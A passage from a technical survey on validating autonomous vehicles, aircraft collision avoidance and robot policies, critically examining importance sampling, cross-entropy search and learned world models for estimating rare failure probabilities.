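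Flight tests can't check a small probability directly either. The ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests of the version for large aircraft. Such flights can include only encounters in which the aircraft can stay safely apart at all times. Even if the team had drawn the 279 encounters at random from the encounter model, the expected number of failures would have been about 0.05 at a failure probability of 1.7 in 10,000. The flights could still check individual parts of the simulation, and the team used the data to update its modelling tools.

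Developers spent 15 months tuning ACAS X, alternating between simulated evaluations and changes to its logic. A policy tuned repeatedly against one encounter model may exploit that model's errors, which would make p_M too low. A second model, fitted to radar data not used in the tuning, would give a fairer estimate of the final risk.

### From aircraft encounters to highway scenes

Wulfe, Chintakindi and colleagues (2018) applied the aviation method to cars in *Real-Time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*. They wanted to predict the probability of a collision 10 to 20 seconds ahead, but real collisions, at about two per million vehicle miles in the United States, are too rare to learn from. They fitted a Bayesian network to highway scenes, with variables such as the gap to the car in front and the difference in speed. They then used the cross-entropy method to learn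 a second network that generates dangerous scenes.

The scenes came from data, but Wulfe and colleagues used hand-written driver models and added mistakes to them, including a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and random lapses of attention. At each step of a tenth of a second, an attentive driver has a 5% chance of becoming distracted, and a distracted one has a 30% chance of recovering. Drivers are therefore inattentive a seventh of the time, but the average lapse lasts only a third of a second, and fewer than one in 1,000 lasts longer than two seconds.

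A glance at a phone can easily last longer than that, so collisions caused by long distractions would be almost absent from this simulator. Importance sampling could not restore them, because its weights recover the probabilities of the base distribution. This mattered less for their purpose, because a simulator with the wrong collision rate can still produce useful training data. They trained a network on simulated and real data together, using a technique that makes it less sensitive to differences between the two, and report that the simulated data improved predictions on real traffic.

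### The highway test of 2018

O'Kelly and colleagues also learned the drivers' behavior, using videos of traffic on a stretch of Interstate 80 about 2 km long in Emeryville, California. They rebuilt that stretch in simulation from survey records and satellite images, then placed the car under test on it with five background vehicles.

Each simulated driver is a neural network that receives the vehicle's speed, lane position and readings from 20 simulated lidar beams, which measure the distance to surrounding objects and how fast that distance is changing. The network outputs a mean and a variance for the throttle and for the steering, and the simulator draws the action from the resulting normal distributions. The 404 random weights described earlier vary the driving style from one rollout to the next.

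The tests covered two policies. One drives by lidar alone, and the other steers from rendered camera images and uses lidar for the throttle. A rollout is dangerous if its minimum time to collision is at most a threshold γ. The tables give the estimated number of dangerous rollouts per 100,000, with standard errors. The last column is the cross-entropy estimate minus the plain Monte Carlo estimate, divided by their combined standard error. The Monte Carlo estimate used there is the one in the first table, from 1.3 million rollouts.

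Lidar policy:

| Threshold γ (seconds) | Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | Plain, 100,000 | Cross-entropy, 100,000 | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24 ± 0.31 | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 1.98 ± 0.89 | +0.8 |
| 0.15 | 8.06 ± 0.79 | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 0.19 | 133 ± 3 | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 | −2.5 |
| 0.20 | 186 ± 4 | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 | −1.5 |

Camera policy:

| Threshold γ (seconds) | Plain, 50,000 rollouts | Cross-entropy, 50,000 | Gap in standard errors |
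|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | −1.1 |
| 0.23 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | −1.1 |
| 0.24 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | −2.5 |
| 0.25 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | −1.3 |

Despite the errors, the camera policy is clearly much safer than the lidar policy in this simulated traffic. The lidar policy was dangerous in 186 of 100,000 rollouts at a threshold of 0.20 seconds, while the camera policy was dangerous in only about 11 of 100,000, even at the looser threshold of 0.22 seconds.

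The individual numbers are harder to interpret. O'Kelly and colleagues describe their goal as estimating the probability of an accident, but a dangerous rollout is not the same as a crash. They measure the time to collision from the centre of the tested car, while a crash happens when the edges of two cars touch. The measured time is still above zero when cars crash, and it is shortest for sideswipes because a car's centre is closer to its sides than to its ends. Their example videos include a crash at 0.56 seconds and a rollout without a crash at 0.23 seconds. A low threshold therefore selects sideswipes and leaves out many front and rear collisions. The result also depends heavily on the exact threshold, γ. For the lidar policy, raising γ from 0.14 to 0.15 seconds makes dangerous rollouts 6.5 times as common.

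### Did the fitted proposal save rollouts?

O'Kelly and colleagues report that the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous rollouts as plain Monte Carlo, and up to 18 times as many for the camera policy. But extra failures only improve the estimate if their weights are similar. At the lowest threshold in the camera table, the cross-entropy method reduced the relative error from 41% to 31%, which plain Monte Carlo could match with only 1.7 times as many rollouts. At 0.25 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate had an error of 30%, against 17% for plain Monte Carlo.

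The tables also leave out the rollouts used for fitting, which bring the total for the lidar policy to 600,000. With that many rollouts, plain Monte Carlo would have found about seven dangerous ones at the lowest threshold, giving an error of 37%, compared with 45% for the cross-entropy method.

The fitting would have produced a net benefit only after about 170,000 final rollouts. For the camera policy, O'Kelly and colleagues needed only 20 fitting rounds of 1,000 rollouts each. If plain Monte Carlo had also been given those rollouts, its error at the lowest threshold would have been about 36%, so the cross-entropy method kept a small advantage there.

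They also claim a speed-up of 10 to 300 times per processor over real-world testing. A factor of up to 30 comes from running the simulation faster than real time, and camera images slow the simulation by a factor of about 15. More fundamentally, they assume in this comparison that a simulated kilometre is as informative as a real one.

### Were the estimates too low?

Seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are below the plain Monte Carlo ones. The estimates for each policy reuse the same rollouts, so this is weaker evidence than seven independent shortfalls would be. But each policy has one shortfall of about 2.5 standard errors. If the estimators were unbiased and their errors roughly normal, the chance of a shortfall that large at one or more of the four thresholds would be at most about 3% per policy.

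A missed failure mode would produce this pattern. The fitted proposal tends to generate rollouts in which traffic boxes in the tested car, so it would rarely sample a second kind of dangerous rollout, such as one in which the car has an open lane and speeds up. Most estimates would then be too low. Occasionally, a rollout of the second kind would appear with a large weight, and both the estimate and its standard error would jump.

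The camera table shows such a jump. Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate more than doubles and its standard error more than quadruples. Multiplying the estimate by 50,000 gives the total weight of the dangerous rollouts, which rises from 9.5 to 22.6. Multiplying the squared standard error by 50,000² gives approximately the sum of their squared weights, which rises from 2.5 to 45.6. The weights of the rollouts added at this step therefore sum to 13.1, and their squared weights sum to about 43.1. The sum of the squared weights can't exceed the sum of the weights times the largest weight, so at least one of these rollouts had a weight of about 3.3 or more.

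A weight above 1 means that a rollout was less likely under the proposal than in ordinary simulated traffic. So the proposal made at least one dangerous rollout less likely. That rollout may belong to a separate failure mode, but a rollout at the edge of a single mode can also have a weight above 1.

The shape of the proposal could also be the cause. O'Kelly and colleagues drew starting positions, headings and speeds from Beta(2, 2) distributions, and allowed the proposal's two parameters to vary from 1.5 to 7. They report that the fitted starting conditions had half the variance of the original ones. Within those parameter limits, a beta distribution that narrow must have at least one parameter above 4. Its density then falls so quickly near the corresponding end of the range of starting values that the average squared weight is infinite if failures occur all the way to that end. For example,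 with both parameters at 4.5, a car that starts a tenth of the way along its range multiplies the weight by about 8. Estimates with such weights are usually a little too low, and their reported errors are too small.

A later user could guard against both problems by mixing in a share of the base distribution, which caps the weights.

O'Kelly and colleagues did not test the other half of the error, the gap between p_M and p_R, or compare any estimate with real crash rates. At two collisions per million miles, ordinary US driving produces about 0.25 collisions per 100,000 stretches of 2 km. The plain estimates in the tables are roughly 5 to 750 times as high, but they include near misses and come from simulations of experimental policies in which six vehicles start close together, so the difference reveals little about the simulator. The recordings also show human drivers reacting to each other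 but never to a self-driving car. O'Kelly and colleagues add that their method can still find dangerous scenarios when the base distribution is inaccurate.

### A real car among virtual traffic

The highway test changed the starting conditions and the choice of drivers but did not intervene during the rollouts. Xu and colleagues, whose 2021 method adjusts the environment at every step, object that changing only the start ignores the interactions that follow. But with adjustments at every step, the weights again compound over long rollouts.

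Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, started from recordings of ordinary driving and used reinforcement learning to train the background vehicles to make adversarial manoeuvres only at critical moments. Most moments in traffic are harmless, and an adversary learns almost nothing from them, so the team removed them from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They call the method *dense* reinforcement learning for this reason.

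Leaving harmless moments unaltered also keeps the average squared weight smaller. The unaltered steps cancel out of the weight, and the estimate stays unbiased. Suppose a drive has 1,000 time steps and each altered step multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1. Altering every step multiplies it by about 10⁴¹, while altering only ten critical steps multiplies it by 2.6.

Feng and colleagues report that their background vehicles made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, compared with 2 to 20 times in the 2018 highway test. These figures don't directly compare the methods, because the policies and traffic models differed and speedups tend to be larger when failures are rarer. Still, one would expect part of the difference because Feng and colleagues' method can change a vehicle's behavior at the critical moment. In the 2018 test, a driver network drawn at the start of a rollout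 may be more aggressive overall, but the simulator cannot make it cut in just when the tested car has nowhere to go.

They also ran a real automated car with its real control software on two test tracks, one laid out as a highway and one as a city. An augmented-reality system added simulated traffic, so any collisions were with simulated vehicles. Using the real car removes the need to model its brakes, tyres and computing delays, any of which could make p_M differ from p_R.

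Testing a real car on a track among virtual ones still requires a model of other drivers. The estimated crash rate is unbiased only with respect to the simulated traffic, so it will be wrong if, say, real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones. The test also cannot show whether the sensors would have picked up a real vehicle in time, because a virtual car reflects no light or laser pulses and the system has to feed it to the tested car by other means.

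### New base distributions since 2025

Search methods have continued to spread, as in the 2026 ship tests by Sitorus and colleagues. In aviation, the basic tools for estimating p are still the ones in this section. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, published in October 2025, presents plain Monte Carlo, importance sampling and the cross-entropy method for this purpose, and adaptive stress testing to look for failures. Engineers now apply these tools to a wider range of traffic, with encounter models for small drones, air ambulance helicopters, gliders, balloons and airships.

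In January 2025, a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C., although TCAS worked as intended. It was the world's first mid-air collision of a jet transport in nine years. The review cites it as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, which will extend the system to helicopters. A collision estimate restricted to encounters between airliners would not have covered this case, even if it had been exactly right for those encounters.

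Aircraft types that hardly fly yet, such as air taxis, may have too few recorded tracks to fit an encounter model, so experts have to supply the missing distributions. If the experts disagree, an engineer can reweight the same rollouts to each expert's distribution, as in the gust example, and see how much the disagreement changes the results.

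## Can the search run in a world model learned entirely from data?

The aircraft and highway simulators in the previous section learned how other traffic behaves but kept hand-written physics. A world model learns the physics too, and it can run much faster than the system that produced its training data. An engineer can therefore try thousands of scenarios in the world model and run only those that seem most likely to cause a failure on the original system.

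### Searching an approximation and checking the original

Engineers used this approach before they had world models. In *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (2019), Menghi, Nejati and colleagues tested a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day in orbit. One requirement was that the satellite never point more than 2 degrees away from its target. A search with a thousand runs would take about two months.

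Their tool, ARIsTEO, works in a loop:

1. Run the original model once and fit an approximate model to its inputs and outputs.
2. Search the approximate model for an input that violates the requirement.
3. Run the original on that input. If it also violates the requirement, report the failure.
4. Otherwise the failure was spurious, so add the new run to the data, refit the approximate model and return to step 2.

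The approximate model can be as simple as a weighted sum of recent values:

y(t) = a1 y(t−1) + a2 y(t−2) + … + b1 u(t−1) + b2 u(t−2) + …

Here y is the satellite's orientation, u is the temperature of a component, and the coefficients are those that minimise the squared error. One simulated day contains almost 2.8 million time steps, so a single run provides enough data to start.

Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, which searches the original model directly, on five models small enough to run many times. They report that ARIsTEO found 23.9% more violations in 31.3% less time. The 23.9% is a difference in percentage points, since on average ARIsTEO found a violation in 48% of runs and S-TaLiRo in 24%. Nearly three quarters of that difference comes from one automotive model, where ARIsTEO succeeded in 95% of runs and S-TaLiRo in 8%. On two home-automation models, ARIsTEO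 had no clear advantage.

For the satellite, ARIsTEO found violations of all three requirements tested, taking about four hours for each. S-TaLiRo found none in four hours, but that is only enough time to run the original model about three times.

Menghi and colleagues chose the form of the approximate model by how often and how quickly it led to real violations, without measuring how accurately it predicted the original's output. This makes sense for a search because step 3 catches the spurious failures. Missed failures are harder to catch because ARIsTEO runs the original only where the approximation predicts a violation, so a dangerous region that looks safe in the approximation may never be tested.

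### Predicting the outcome from the starting configuration

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, predict failure from the starting configuration, without a rollout. Their tool, INDAGO, trains a classifier that gives each configuration a failure score between 0 and 1. In a parking task, the configuration lists the target slot, the occupied slots, and the car's position and heading. Like the predictor of Uesato and colleagues, the classifier learns from the policy's training log.

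INDAGO repeatedly changes a configuration to raise its score, whereas Uesato and colleagues picked the riskiest of many random configurations. Its hill climber can use the classifier's gradient to choose which value to change. For example, it might turn the car to face away from the target slot. Its genetic algorithm keeps a population of configurations, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. Both methods can start from configurations that caused failures during training.

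INDAGO found 50% more failures than the sampling method of Uesato and colleagues in tests on parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, and those failures were about 75% more diverse by a clustering-based measure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends INDAGO by making the variety of configurations a second goal of the search.

### How DreamTest imagines an episode

INDAGO's classifier ignores everything that happened between the start of an episode and its outcome. DreamTest, the world model introduced earlier, learns from those steps as well. Xu and colleagues built it as a *recurrent state-space model*, a network that carries a memory from one time step to the next and combines it with a random latent vector. The starting configuration determines the initial memory. Each imagined step then goes as follows:

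1. A learned copy of the policy chooses an action, based on the memory and the latent vector.
2. The network updates its memory using the action, the latent vector and the configuration.
3. It draws a new latent vector from a distribution that depends on the updated memory.
4. It predicts the next observation and reward, the probability d that the episode ends at this step, and the probability y that an episode ending here is a failure.

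During training, the network infers each latent vector partly from the logged observation. An untested configuration has no logged observations, so the network must also learn to predict latent vectors without them. Training therefore penalises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the latent distribution inferred with the observation and the one predicted without it. Training fits the failure prediction y only at the last step of each logged episode, when the outcome is known.

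A rollout's score weights each failure prediction by the probability that the episode ends at that step:

s = Σ S(t−1) d(t) y(t), where S(t) = (1 − d(1)) × … × (1 − d(t)).

S(t) is the probability that the episode is still running after step t, and S(0) is 1. Suppose an imagined episode has three steps with ending probabilities of 10%, 50% and 100%, and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. The weights are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.02 + 0.36 + 0.045 = 0.425. The highest prediction alone would give 0.8, and the last alone would give 0.1. The weighted score ranked configurations better than either alternative in all three of DreamTest's tasks.

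### What DreamTest found

The tasks were parking, keeping a humanoid upright and driving a small car around a track. Xu and colleagues first measured how well DreamTest ranks configurations that were not in its training data. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of true failures near the top of the list. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the overall failure rate.

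| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Best of five simpler models | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |

DreamTest clearly outperformed the simpler models on the parking and driving tasks, but its small lead on the humanoid task was not statistically significant. Even in parking, most of the configurations it ranked highly were safe, because failures are rare.

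In the main experiment, each method had 50 runs in the original simulator. A failure counted as new if its configuration differed from every logged failure after rounding to four decimal places. The table shows the average number of new failures over ten repetitions, with the best-performing search algorithm for each type of model.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten DreamTest models, averaged | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
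| Ten simpler models, averaged | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| One DreamTest model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| One simpler model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Random testing and fuzzing | below 1 | at most 4 | below 1 |

Fuzzing here means mutating configurations and running every candidate in the simulator. Every learned model did much better than fuzzing, so much of the benefit comes from using the training log at all. A world model adds a smaller benefit. The difference between the first two rows is significant for driving (p = 0.005) and parking (p = 0.019) but not for the humanoid (p = 0.10). These p-values are not corrected for choosing the best search algorithm after seeing the results.

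The choice of search mattered as much as the choice of model. For driving, the averaged DreamTest models found 12.2 new failures by ranking 3,000 random tracks, but only 3.8 with a genetic algorithm that started from logged failures. The genetic algorithm produced 36.8 failures out of 50, but 33.0 were exact copies of logged ones. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest located the dangerous region around a known failure so precisely that the search stayed there. INDAGO's less accurate classifier found 5.5 new failures with the same algorithm, perhaps because its noisier scores let the search move farther from known failures.

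A tiny change to a configuration is enough to make it count as new, so two new failures can still have the same cause. To check for this, Xu and colleagues grouped the failures by how the episodes unfolded. In driving, ranking found failures in an average of 4.8 groups per run, compared with 1.1 for the genetic algorithm.

All the confirmations came from single runs in the original simulators. They show that DreamTest can predict failures in another simulator, but none involved a physical car or robot.

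### Does imagining the episode help?

Xu and colleagues shortened the imagined episodes to see whether the later steps matter. The table gives the same ranking measure, this time scored against the logged outcomes. A random ranking would score 0.026, 0.070 and 0.115.

| Part of the episode imagined | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| First step | 0.041 | 0.080 | 0.111 |
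| A quarter | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Half | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| All | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| None, with a separately trained classifier | 0.121 | 0.205 | 0.177 |

The first five rows make imagined steps look more useful than they are. The failure predictor was trained only on the ends of episodes. Cutting an episode short gives it states unlike those it was trained on, so without imagined steps it does little better than chance.

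The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the same trained network's representation of the configuration, with an added classifier that predicts the outcome directly. Imagining the whole episode more than doubles that classifier's score in driving. The improvement in parking is only just significant (p = 0.049), and there is practically none for the humanoid. Xu and colleagues point out that the humanoid's configuration already specifies its joint angles and speeds, which largely determine whether it falls. On a track, the outcome depends more on how the policy handles successive bends.

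### Ranking scenarios and estimating probabilities

*The Pursuit of Diversity* describes INDAGO's score as an estimated failure probability. Xu and colleagues more cautiously use DreamTest's score only to rank configurations, because it is not necessarily *calibrated*. A calibrated score matches the observed failure rate, so about 20% of the configurations that score 0.2 fail.

One reason is that failures are overrepresented in the training batches. Suppose failures make up 2.6% of a log, as they do in parking, and training raises their share to 25%. This multiplies the odds of failure by about 12.5. A model that learns the new proportions perfectly will give a configuration with a true risk of 0.1% a score of 1.2%, and one with a true risk of 10% a score of 58%. The riskier configuration still ranks first, so a search works just as well, but averaging the scores would greatly overestimate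 the failure rate.

An engineer could correct for this because she knows how she changed the proportions, but the log itself is harder to correct. When Xu and colleagues reran logged parking configurations with the finished policy, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. A model perfectly calibrated to the log would therefore overstate the finished policy's risk in parking by a factor of almost two. In driving, the failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%.

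The logged configurations may not represent the base distribution either. At a failure rate of 12.8%, 50 random tracks should produce about six failures, but random testing found fewer than one. This suggests the logged tracks were harder than those the generator normally produces.

Errors also build up during imagined episodes. After 30 steps, DreamTest's state predictions for the humanoid and the car had only 8% to 9% less error than always guessing the average training trajectory. In driving, the imagined car sometimes continues past the point where the real episode ends in a crash, which pushes scores towards zero. The ranking can still be correct if dangerous tracks score higher than safe ones, but a probability estimate would be wrong.

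DreamTest scores a configuration in about a millisecond, so it could score ten million of them in under three hours, but that would reduce only the sampling error.

The engineer can still use the scores to help estimate p in the original simulator. She can build a proposal distribution from them, as Uesato and colleagues did with their predictor, then run the actual policy on configurations drawn from it.

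### Steering a generated video towards failure

DreamTest can score thousands of configurations because each takes little time. A video world model may need a minute or more for a single short clip. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) therefore steers each clip towards a failure described in text. It uses Vista, a driving model, and Ctrl-World, a model of a robot arm.

Both models turn random noise into video in 50 stages. For a given camera history and sequence of actions, the starting noise completely determines the video. It consists of 921,600 numbers in Vista and 57,600 in Ctrl-World, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. StressDream keeps the actions fixed and searches for noise that leads to a failure:

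1. Generate a video from the current noise.
2. Ask a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, whether the failure occurs. For example, the question might be whether any coffee beans have spilled. The score is ln P(yes) − ln P(no).
3. Change the noise in the direction that raises this score, with a penalty for noise that no longer looks random.
4. Repeat 10 times for the robot or 20 times for driving, and return the video with the highest score.

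Calculating the exact gradient requires working backwards through all 50 stages, which takes too much memory for Vista. Seo and colleagues instead use a multiple of the gradient at the finished video.

The penalty in step 3 discourages unusual noise, which can produce nonsense such as a car that changes shape. One part penalises noise vectors of unusual length. A vector of D standard normal numbers almost always has a length close to √D, which is 960 for Vista and 240 for Ctrl-World, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The other parts penalise correlations between the numbers and patterns that favour particular spatial frequencies.

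StressDream tests a fixed, planned sequence of actions rather than a policy that reacts to what happens. The policy never sees the generated frames, so it cannot brake when another car stops or adjust its grip when a bag tips over.

### How well does the steering detect failures?

Seo and colleagues first used a simple simulated car whose true rules of motion they knew. At each step, the steering command had a 20% chance of being reversed, and the car failed if it entered a circular area. They took 5,000 action sequences, simulated each one 10,000 times under the true rules, and labelled a sequence as dangerous if at least one run failed.

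StressDream found more of the dangerous sequences than a single random sample or the worst of ten. It also raised few false alarms on the safe ones. Without the noise penalty, it often generated failures that could not happen. An alternative, *classifier guidance*, had the same problem. It adjusts the image at each stage of noise removal instead of adjusting the starting noise.

The robot-arm experiment used 100 recorded failures from six tasks, such as stacking blocks and pouring coffee beans, and replayed the recorded actions in the world model. People who judged the resulting videos saw a failure in 54% of cases with ordinary generation and 94% with steering.

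That result is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a method that generated a failure every time would score 100%. StressDream also generated failures for some recordings in which the robot had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that some of these attempts may have been risky and succeeded by luck. Repeating the same actions many times on the robot could settle this, since a single recorded outcome doesn't show how likely failure was.

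There is indirect evidence that the warnings were useful. When Seo and colleagues retrained a robot policy with the flagged demonstrations at a tenth of their usual weight, the policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%.

Steering can only find failures that the world model can generate. A version of Vista without extra training on collision videos did not produce collisions even when steered towards them. In one example, the other car vanished.

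### Does a likelihood weight survive the steering?

StressDream returns a video without an importance weight, and the steering makes one very hard to compute. The weight would be p0(ε)/q(ε), where ε is the final noise, p0 is the standard normal density, and q is the density with which the whole search produces ε. It is easy to calculate p0(ε), but calculating q(ε) would require tracking how every update stretches or compresses a space with tens of thousands of dimensions. StressDream also rescales the noise when its length drifts too far from √D. This maps many different vectors to the same one, so the final noise may not even have an ordinary density.

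The numerator alone doesn't show how rare a failure is either. Suppose a failure in Ctrl-World happens when one combination of the 57,600 noise numbers, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, exceeds 4.265. As in the gust example, the probability is 1 in 100,000. Setting the combination to 4.265 and leaving the rest random increases the typical length of the noise vector from 240 to about 240.04, a small change compared with the normal variation of 0.7. Noise that causes a one-in-100,000 failure can therefore look as ordinary as noise that causes a failure that happens half the time. The penalty keeps the video plausible under the world model, but it doesn't measure how often the failure occurs.

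An engineer could try to estimate a probability by importance sampling, using a proposal whose mean is shifted towards the steered noise. In this example, the estimate would need about 480 videos with a shift of 4.48 in exactly the right direction, which would take 8 to 16 hours at one to two minutes per video.

Real steering also moves the noise in directions unrelated to the failure. With a total shift of length 20, weights would typically differ by factors of hundreds of millions. Seo and colleagues report that their shifts are much smaller than the distance between two random noise vectors. That distance is about 340 for Ctrl-World, so a shift could be much smaller and still cause weight collapse.

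Ordinary random generation was worse than StressDream at finding failures, but it does estimate the probability of failure for a given starting scene and sequence of actions, if people label the videos correctly. However, for a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, generating the usual ten million samples would take at least 19 years on one machine.

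## Does a learned simulator fail where the real system fails?

A learned simulator can produce *spurious failures*, where the policy fails in the simulator but would succeed in the reference environment, and *missed failures*, where the policy succeeds in the simulator but would fail in the reference environment. Spurious failures waste testing time and can make a good policy look dangerous. Missed failures are worse because they can make a dangerous policy look ready to use.

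### How small error rates distort a small probability

Suppose a policy fails in the real system in 1 scenario in 10,000, and the simulator reproduces 70% of these failures but wrongly shows a failure in 1 in 1,000 of the other scenarios. A million scenarios drawn from the base distribution then divide roughly as follows.

| | Policy really fails | Policy really succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator shows a failure | 70 | 1,000 |
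| Simulator shows a success | 30 | 998,900 |

Only 70 of the 1,070 simulated failures, or 6.5%, are real. The simulated failure probability p_M is 107 in 100,000, about 11 times the real one. If h is the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces and s is the share of successes that it turns into failures, then

p_M = h p_R + s(1 − p_R).

In 99.9% of scenarios, this simulator correctly predicts whether the policy fails. A simulator in which the policy never failed would be correct in 99.99% of them, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

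The second term of the formula hardly changes when the policy improves. If developers made the policy ten times safer and h and s stayed the same, p_M would fall only from 107 to 101 in 100,000, and fewer than 1% of the simulated failures would be real.

The two errors can also cancel. If s were 3 in 100,000, p_M would equal p_R, even though 30% of the simulated failures would be spurious and 30% of the real ones would be missing. A correct failure probability therefore doesn't prove that the simulator produces the same failures as the real system.

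The simulator in the table is good enough for an engineer who only wants to find failures. If she reruns the failures it predicts in the reference environment, about one in 15 will be real, compared with one in 10,000 scenarios picked at random. The failures it misses are much harder to find. The 30 in the table are among almost a million simulated successes, and she would need to rerun about 33,000 of those successes to find one.

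### Why a search collects spurious failures

Even a simulator whose errors average zero will produce mostly spurious failures if real ones are rare enough. In the gust example, 1 gust in 100,000 exceeds the failure threshold of 4.265. Suppose the simulator treats each gust as slightly stronger or weaker than it is, depending on details of the scenario unrelated to the gust, and this error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then p_M is 6.8 in 100,000, nearly seven times too high. Many more scenarios lie just below the threshold than just above it, so the errors push more scenarios into failure than out of it.

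The simulator still reproduces about 65% of the real failures, but fewer than 10% of the failures it produces are real. In the average simulated failure, the gust is 3.6, which the policy would survive, and the simulator's error adds 0.9. A search for the most likely failure does no better. If it can control the details that cause the error, it will return a gust of 3.41 with an error of 0.85.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the same selection effect in a search for successful plans. They used the cross-entropy method, without importance weights, to find actions that a world model predicted would reach a goal. After every round they ran the current plan in the original simulator. On a task with 148 navigation problems, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. Meanwhile, the world model predicted that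 the plans kept getting closer to the goal.

A plan can score well because it is good or because the world model mispredicts its outcome, and a longer search finds more plans of the second kind. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. They did not search for failures, but the same algorithm, if used to find failures, should find spurious ones for the same reason.

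### Why simulators miss failures

Robot recordings mostly show successes. Failures often depend on a particular combination of motion, object position and contact (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026, *FailureGen*), so collecting a variety of them takes many physical runs. Many datasets also deliberately leave out failed attempts.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short argument for why such data may not be enough. Suppose the robot took only one action, π(x), in each recorded situation x. If f(x, a) is any predictor of success from the situation and the action, then h(x) = f(x, π(x)) ignores the action and fits the recordings equally well. A model can therefore fit the recordings without learning what a different action would have done.

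Suppose the data also contain pairs in which one action succeeded and another failed from the same situation. A predictor that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is 50%, for a total logarithmic loss of 2 ln 2, about 1.39, per pair. A predictor that uses the action can bring this loss close to zero. The argument proves only that a predictor can ignore actions and still fit success-only data. Whether trained networks do so has to be tested empirically.

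In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that many current world models often show success when a robot's actions should lead to failure. They call this tendency *optimism bias*. They altered the actions in successful robot recordings so that the task should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object early, and had 12 versions of current world models generate the resulting video. Nine of the 12 showed the expected failure less than half the time.

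Training a world model on more successes can make it preserve fewer failures. The 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo completed 14% of tasks under normal actions and preserved 49% of the failures. After further training on mostly successful recordings, it completed 92% of tasks but preserved only 23% of the failures. The original model may have preserved more failures partly because it showed fewer successes, but that can't be the whole explanation, since a larger version of DreamDojo completed only 18% of tasks and preserved only 13% of the failures.

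Yang and colleagues used basic physics to decide which altered actions should fail, without running them. Xu, Hu and colleagues applied the same six types of alteration to other tasks and ran the altered actions in a conventional simulator. Even at the strongest setting, the robot completed the task in 178 of 336 runs. Some of the "optimistic" videos in MiraBench may therefore have been correct.

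### Comparing failures in detail

A simulator can have roughly the right failure rate and still show the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same policies from matching starting scenes in world models and in reference environments. The reference environments were two conventional simulators, RoboTwin (for two-armed robots) and LIBERO (for a single arm), and a physical humanoid robot, the G1.

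Annotators labelled each failure as a planning failure (the robot went for the wrong object or did things in the wrong order) or an execution failure (it attempted the right step but failed, for example by dropping the object). The frequency error in the table is the difference between the world model and the reference in how often each type occurs, averaged over the two types. Zhang and colleagues also reran the policies in the two reference simulators to see how much the results vary by chance.

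| | RoboTwin | LIBERO | G1 humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models tested | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Tasks | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Policies per task | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Frequency error (percentage points) | 15.9 to 33.5 | 27.1 to 38.1 | 9.2 to 23.6 |
| Same, between repeated reference runs | 6.1 | 4.5 | not measured |
| Failure boundaries with the right direction | 26% to 76% | 0% to 18% | not tested |
| Same, between repeated reference runs | 95% to 100% | 85% to 95% | not tested |

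A *failure boundary* is a pair of similar conditions between which the policy's success rate changes sharply. Zhang and colleagues moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. For each simulator, they chose 60 pairs of neighbouring steps whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then remeasured the rates with new random seeds.

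On RoboTwin, the world models understated the change in success rate in 400 of 420 comparisons (95.2%). Turning a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees away from its original orientation cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but two world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted an improvement. The 420 comparisons reuse the same 60 pairs, so they are not independent. The pairs also involve large changes, so a world model whose predictions barely varied would understate nearly all of them. Such insensitivity is still a serious fault in a simulator meant to show where a policy starts to fail.

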